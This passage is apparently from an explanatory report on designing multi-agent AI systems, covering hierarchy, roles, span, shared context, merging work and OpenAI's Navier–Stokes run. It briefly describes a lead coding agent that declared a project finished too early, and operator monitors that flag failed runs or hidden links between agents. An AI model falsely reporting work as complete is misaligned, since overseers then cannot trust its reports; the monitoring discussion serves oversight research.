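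Where logs are missing, the operator can look for pairs of agents whose behaviour changes together. This takes a lot of data. In the group of ten teams, the design rules out links between 4,950 − 495 = 4,455 pairs of agents. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 45 of these pairs even if every team were perfectly isolated. If there were five hidden links and the test found four, only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

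A stricter test reduces the false alarms but needs more observations. Suppose two agents' activity has a correlation of 0.2. At the 1% significance level, detecting this four times out of five takes about 290 independent observations of the pair. Detecting it as often with only one expected false alarm across all 4,455 pairs takes about 500. By then the group may have finished its work or changed its structure. Even a real correlation doesn't prove that two agents are linked, because agents running on the same model may react to the same news in the same way.

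Automatic detectors that look for unusual structure have had limited success so far. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that looks for repeated cycles and another that looks for rare patterns in a run's graph. Given one failed and one successful run, the first detector rated the failed run more suspicious 67% of the time and the second 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting steps did better, at 72%. The test was hard because an agent that gives up early leaves no odd structure, and all the runs had only one agent. Unexpected links between teams might be easier to spot, but that would need a separate test.

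Naagarajan and Streif's best single signal came from the model's internal states and reached 79%, but false alarms were a problem. With the detector set to flag 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alarms were real when 5% of runs failed. In 1,000 runs, it would catch about 32 of the 50 failures and raise 95 false alarms. When 1% of runs failed, only 6% of alarms were real. They therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first. The detector needs a reference set of successful runs from each deployment, and the operator has to build a new set after changing the agent.

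## Choosing a structure

Designers have to decide whether one agent would be enough, who chooses each agent's work, how many agents report to each coordinator, what the agents share and who combines the results. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from companies describing what worked for them and from experiments that vary one or two choices at a time.

### One agent or several

In June 2025, two companies published what looked like opposite advice a day apart. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for a single agent. Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, gave the example of copying the phone game Flappy Bird. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misreads its instructions and draws scenery from Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. Even if both subagents get the full history of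 the job, the bird and the background may still come out in different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. The argument has four steps:

1. Every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down, such as a visual style.
2. Agents working at the same time cannot see each other's unwritten decisions.
3. Conflicting decisions spoil the result.
4. Therefore, one agent should normally do the whole job in sequence. If the history gets too long, a separate model can compress it.

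Anthropic argued for using several agents. On its internal research test, a group led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The comparison did not control for token use. Anthropic's groups typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and its single agents about four times as many, so a group used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they let a system use enough tokens on a problem, which one agent with one context window may be unable to do.

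The two positions were closer than they looked. Anthropic said that most coding was a poor fit for groups of agents, and Yan approved of subagents that only answer questions. The third step of Yan's argument is much weaker for research than for programming, because two agents that search different archives may duplicate work but can't break each other's results.

Both companies have since moderated their positions. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses several agents in its products but usually lets only one write code, while the others contribute advice. One reviews the code and finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. Letting a cheap model consult a more capable one worked poorly because the cheap model did not reliably identify when it needed help, but the same arrangement worked well between two leading models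 with different strengths. For larger jobs, a manager agent can now divide work among other copies of Devin. Yan still considers free networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

In January 2026, Anthropic advised developers to start with one agent and to divide work by the context it needs, not by type of work. Under this approach, an agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. In one experiment, agents split into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer roles used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. In October, Anthropic said that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. But in November it reported that 1,000 agents with a shared database had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

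These reports are compatible, because a formal proof divides into lemmas that a program can check one by one. Yan notes that the most striking demonstrations of large groups have all had a simple test of success. One of them produced a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents wrote it in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler met its target of compiling the Linux operating system's kernel, but few business tasks have such a clear target.

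When all the relevant facts fit in one context window, a single agent has a large advantage over a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

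### Planners and workers

The best-known case for an imposed hierarchy comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor began with agents of equal status. They shared a file in which each agent claimed a task and recorded its progress. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, the system let only one agent lock the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

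The lock accounts for much of that slowdown. If an agent needs the lock for 40% of the time a task takes, the group can do at most 2.5 agents' worth of work (1/0.4), however many agents it has. A group with a boss would hit the same limit if its members needed the same lock. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems or the project as a whole.

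Cursor therefore separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents in this arrangement spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

Cursor soon changed this arrangement. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that each cycle had to wait for the slowest worker, and that a plan made at the start couldn't adapt to new problems. Cursor next tried a single lead agent that planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. This agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early. The design that followed has no judge, and its planners write no code. A planner whose area is too large creates sub-planners for parts of it. Each worker has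 its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task.

In July 2026, Cursor tested a further redesign against the older system. Each system had four hours to build a version of the SQLite database program from its 835-page manual, using the same models. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that, depending on the models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests and the old one 11% to 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes before Cursor paused it in the second hour, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

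This comparison shows that two systems with nearly the same chain of command can perform very differently. It does not test hierarchy against equality, because both systems had planners and workers. In the old system, planners unaware of one another created three separate packages for SQL, a database query language. The new system's planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy settled the same question.

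Cursor's original move from equals to planners was based on engineering experience, without a controlled comparison. Cursor changed its prompts and models along the way, and Lin thought the prompts mattered more than either the models or the harness. A fair test would use the same task, models and budget for equals and planners, with equal effort spent on the prompts for each.

### Agents that choose their own roles

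The case for self-organisation has more experimental support. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports more than 25,000 task runs with 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a security overhaul, and a separate language model scored the answers from 0.25 to 1. Four arrangements differed in what agents knew when they took on a role:

| Arrangement | How an agent gets its role | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
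|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns all the roles | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses in a fixed order, after reading all the earlier agents' finished work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All announce their intended roles, then all choose | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only the roles taken in earlier tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

The sequential arrangement did 14% better than central coordination when there were 16 agents, and 44% better than full autonomy when there were eight. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, it did about 12% better than central coordination. Agents in the sequential arrangement could also decline to take part if they had nothing to add.

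These results don't show that freedom is better than hierarchy in general, because full autonomy scored well below central coordination and the comparisons used only eight or 16 agents. The runs with up to 256 agents used easy tasks, on which quality was about 0.96 at every size from 64 upwards. They show that adding agents didn't reduce quality, but not that self-chosen roles beat a coordinator at that scale.

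The sequential agents also had better information. Each could read everything the earlier agents had produced, while the coordinator's workers acted in parallel and could not see one another's results. Dochkina attributes the sequential agents' advantage to this difference. If that is right, a coordinator that assigned roles one at a time, and showed each worker the earlier results, might do just as well. Researchers would need to test that version before crediting the gain to agents choosing their own roles.

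Dochkina found that weaker models did worse with free roles than with fixed ones. In a separate test with eight agents, free roles lowered GLM-5's score by 9.6% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.5%. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation works only for models above some level of ability, partly because weaker ones are poor at judging when they have nothing to contribute. Claude declined to take part 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5.

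This threshold rests mainly on one model at one group size. GLM-5 was also one of the models that did better in the sequential arrangement than under a coordinator, and the 44% gain came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Weaker models may choose roles well enough only when they can see what the others have done.

### Why a fixed order helps

Agents that choose at the same moment tend to choose the same thing. If eight agents each pick one of eight roles at random, they will fill only 8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸), or about 5.3, of the roles on average. Agents built on the same model do worse than random, because they have the same preferences. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents together on building a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. If the agents choose in turn and can see the earlier choices, they can fill all eight roles without anyone assigning them.

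This helps to reconcile Dochkina's results with Cursor's. Cursor's equal-status agents saw which tasks others had claimed, which is closer to Dochkina's broadcast arrangement than to the sequential one, and in both cases a group with somebody in charge did better. The remaining disagreement is over whether a planner is better than a sequential queue, and the answer may depend on the size of the group. In a queue, each agent reads the work of all those before it, so 16 agents need 16 turns and 120 readings (16 × 15 / 2), while 256 agents would need 256 turns and 32,640 readings. Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once, so a queue would have left nearly all of them waiting.

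Dochkina suggests letting agents work in batches, with each batch reading the output of earlier ones. With batches of 16, 256 agents would need only 16 rounds, although agents in the same batch could again duplicate one another's work.

The type of task probably matters too. A business plan can include sixteen contributions even if they overlap, but sixteen edits to one program may stop it from running. Cursor's hierarchy also leaves a good deal to the agents. It fixes the types of role, but planners determine the shape of the tree by deciding how to divide an area and when to create sub-planners. Dochkina instead fixed the order and let the agents determine their roles.

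Anthropic compared three prompts when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game. It told the agents to form teams in one prompt, specified the types of team in another, and made one agent the chief executive in the third. The choice of prompt made little difference, but all the games were bad, so any benefit from a better structure would have been hard to see. The choice of model mattered a great deal. With 80 agents, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes and merged few of them, while newer models merged most of theirs.

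### One rule for every agent

A third option is to train agents to coordinate, so that they need neither assigned nor chosen roles. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one rule that every agent in a group follows. At each step, an agent sees the task, its private evidence, its current commitment and short notes from its neighbours, but not any agent's name or the size of the group. It uses this information to decide what to do, what to tell its neighbours and whether to change its commitment.

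Each note records how new a claim is, how much support it has, how much evidence conflicts with it, and when it will expire. Passing on a note can't increase its recorded support, and each pass shortens its remaining life. Repetition alone therefore can't strengthen a claim, as it can strengthen a majority opinion when agents copy one another.

To train the rule, Zou and colleagues had a model imitate a teacher's decisions and predict how an agent's surroundings would change. They also shuffled the notes and relabelled the neighbours so that the model would learn to ignore the notes' order and the neighbours' labels.

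In one test, each agent had part of the information needed for an answer and could communicate only with its neighbours. With 64 agents, Waggle succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for groups whose messages didn't persist or whose rules the designers had fixed. The same learned rule worked on a second test about movement in space, and kept over 96% of the quality of rules trained for a single setting. The groups that scored 15% had no orchestrator, so the result doesn't show that learned rules beat a hierarchy. Learned rules are most attractive when the group's size keeps changing or no agent can reach all the others.

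Zou and colleagues also prove that such a rule cannot single out a leader if all the agents follow it, start in perfectly symmetrical positions and have no source of randomness that tells them apart, because they will stay symmetrical. Something has to distinguish the agents, such as different evidence, a random number or a place in a queue.

### Span and depth

A designer who chooses a hierarchy next decides its span, the number of agents directly under each coordinator. The wider the span, the fewer the levels. Suppose 1,000 workers send findings upwards, each report, starting with the worker's own, keeps 90% of what matters, and each coordinator reads its reports one at a time.

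| Span | Levels of coordinators | Number of coordinators | Share that reaches the top | Reports read in turn, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 334 | 59% | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 73% | 30 |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 81% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 1,000 |

A finding passes through three reports at a span of 10 and two at a span of 32. The wider tree preserves more of the finding and needs fewer coordinators, but each coordinator has to read 32 reports instead of 10. If reading a report takes a minute and each level waits for the one below, a finding reaches the top in 30 minutes in the narrower tree and 64 minutes in the wider one.

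A coordinator probably summarises 32 reports less well than 10, because models use long contexts less reliably than short ones. The calculation assumes no such difference. However, a worker's report passes through only one coordinator's summary on its way to the top at a span of 32, compared with two at a span of 10. The wider tree therefore keeps its advantage as long as that one summary preserves more than 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the important information. A designer can measure this by planting a few important facts in workers' reports and counting how many reach the top.

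A single coordinator for all 1,000 workers would in theory lose the least information, but if each worker's report were 2,000 tokens long, the coordinator would have to read two million tokens, ten times the context window of Anthropic's 2025 research system. With a span of 32, a coordinator would read 64,000 tokens, and with a span of 10, it would read 20,000.

Instructions can also be misunderstood as they pass down the hierarchy. If about one instruction in 16 is misunderstood at each handoff, the rate He estimated, an instruction has an 18% chance of going wrong over three handoffs and a 12% chance over two.

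The losses may also be systematic. Coordinators built on the same model are likely to agree about what is worth reporting, so an ordinary finding that survives the first summary will probably survive the rest, while an odd detail such as the June deadline may disappear at the first step in every branch. Adding a reference to the original document helps, because a coordinator that doubts a summary can then check the source. Lin has workers report concerns and departures from the plan as well as what they did, which makes unusual details more likely to survive.

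The span can vary within a group. If 900 of 1,000 workers run routine pass-or-fail tests, an ordinary program can count the results, so no coordinator has to read 900 reports. The other 100 workers, whose findings need interpretation, can report to coordinators that each oversee ten. Cursor's planners create sub-planners only where an area is too large for one planner, so the depth of the hierarchy varies with the task.

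### What agents share

In 2025, Yan advised sharing as much as possible, including the full record of what other agents did, while Cursor's workers are given no information about the larger project. Each approach suits a different job. An agent that continues another agent's work needs information about the decisions behind it, but an agent that checks the work may do better without that information.

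Yan found that Cognition's code reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer had to work out what the program did from the code alone, so it could question choices the coding agent had taken for granted, including unsafe instructions from the user. It also started with an almost empty context window, while the coding agent's might hold hours of history. The reviewer's findings then went back to the coding agent, whose context included what the user wanted, so it could reject suggestions outside the task. Without this filtering, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or override the user's wishes.

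Sharing decisions often adds less overhead than sharing histories. In Cursor's July system, planners record design decisions in common documents. Code that depends on a decision references the relevant document, and the compiler checks that reference. An agent may also change central code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment. This gets the explanation to the agents that need it without messaging hundreds of others.

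Lin also describes a "Field Guide", a folder of advice that agents write for their successors. Every new agent starts with the folder's index, and a limit on the number of lines forces agents to choose what to keep. Lin calls the early results promising. However, every team shares the guide, so one wrong entry could mislead them all.

Agents can also share nothing until the end. Anthropic compared the two approaches in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. One group of 45 agents coordinated on a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. In the other group, agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

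The coordinating group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of its finds were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Leaving those out, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the independent agents found nine others that the group's much larger search missed. The coordinating agents built tools and specialised, which should help more in a longer search. Assigning areas guarantees that some agent checks the unpromising ones.

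### Who combines the work

An integrator is an agent that checks and merges everyone's work to keep the whole consistent. Cursor tried this and found that hundreds of workers were waiting for one integrator. At its peak, the browser project had about 1,000 changes an hour. At one minute per change, an integrator would need nearly 17 hours to process an hour's changes. Cursor removed the role, and in January Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves.

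By July Cursor had partly reversed this. Lin reported that workers were bad at resolving conflicts and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The new system gives each conflict to an agent that had no part in either change. This agent is much less of a bottleneck than the old integrator because most changes never reach it. If 5% of 1,000 changes an hour conflicted and each conflict took a minute to resolve, the agent would have 50 minutes of work an hour, and Cursor could run several at once.

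Merging agents' work also requires deciding how strict to be about errors. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in one another's way. Lin found it better to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors and have an agent clean up before release. This is sensible for code that nobody is using yet, but it would be reckless for agents that send payments, because their mistakes do harm before the final check.

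Cognition's single writer avoids most of the problem, since there is only one set of edits. The writer still has to merge advice, but a bad suggestion does no harm unless the writer accepts it. This is slower, because only one agent at a time can work on the product. A team can let several agents work at once by assigning one writer to each part that has a stable interface, the modular division Parnas recommended.

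A high rate of successful merges doesn't prove that agents are working well together. In Anthropic's game experiment, groups built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes partly because agents rarely touched one another's files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 groups merged often while sharing much of their work. Keeping to separate files is a good strategy if the files fit together at the end, but somebody has to check that they do.

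### The Navier–Stokes run as a design

OpenAI combined several of these choices in September 2026, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth flow lasts forever under certain conditions, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company assigned some groups of agents to A and B and others to C and D.

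The agents could communicate within their group, run code and use a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts for the others.

The groups worked separately because nobody knew which answer was right, and agents that talk freely tend to converge on one view. A group asked to find a breakdown could keep looking for one even if most agents elsewhere expected smooth flow. Delaying the exchange gave each approach time to produce something before the others influenced it. In the terms used earlier, this is a nearly decomposable design, with heavy communication inside groups and a few deliberate exchanges between them.

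Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and unexpectedly solved it. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. People therefore made the largest decisions about where to put effort, even though the agents did the mathematics.

The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents evidently did far more thinking and writing on their own than talking. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price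 of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, but OpenAI used an internal model whose real cost is unknown.

Mathematics suits this design because combining findings is relatively safe. A mistaken lemma may waste time, but it can't remain in the machine-checked proof, which GPT-6 Astra completed in another 17 hours. Market forecasts have no such check, so passing one group's best idea to all the others could spread a mistake as quickly as a useful finding.

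The run doesn't show that the design was necessary. OpenAI changed the model partway through, and it has not published a comparison with one large group, with fewer agents or with groups that never exchanged findings. OpenAI also didn't explain in its announcement how the 10,000 agents divided the work, or whether any of them led the rest. Repeating the Euler problem, which needed only about 100 agents, would be a much cheaper way to compare separate groups with a single one.
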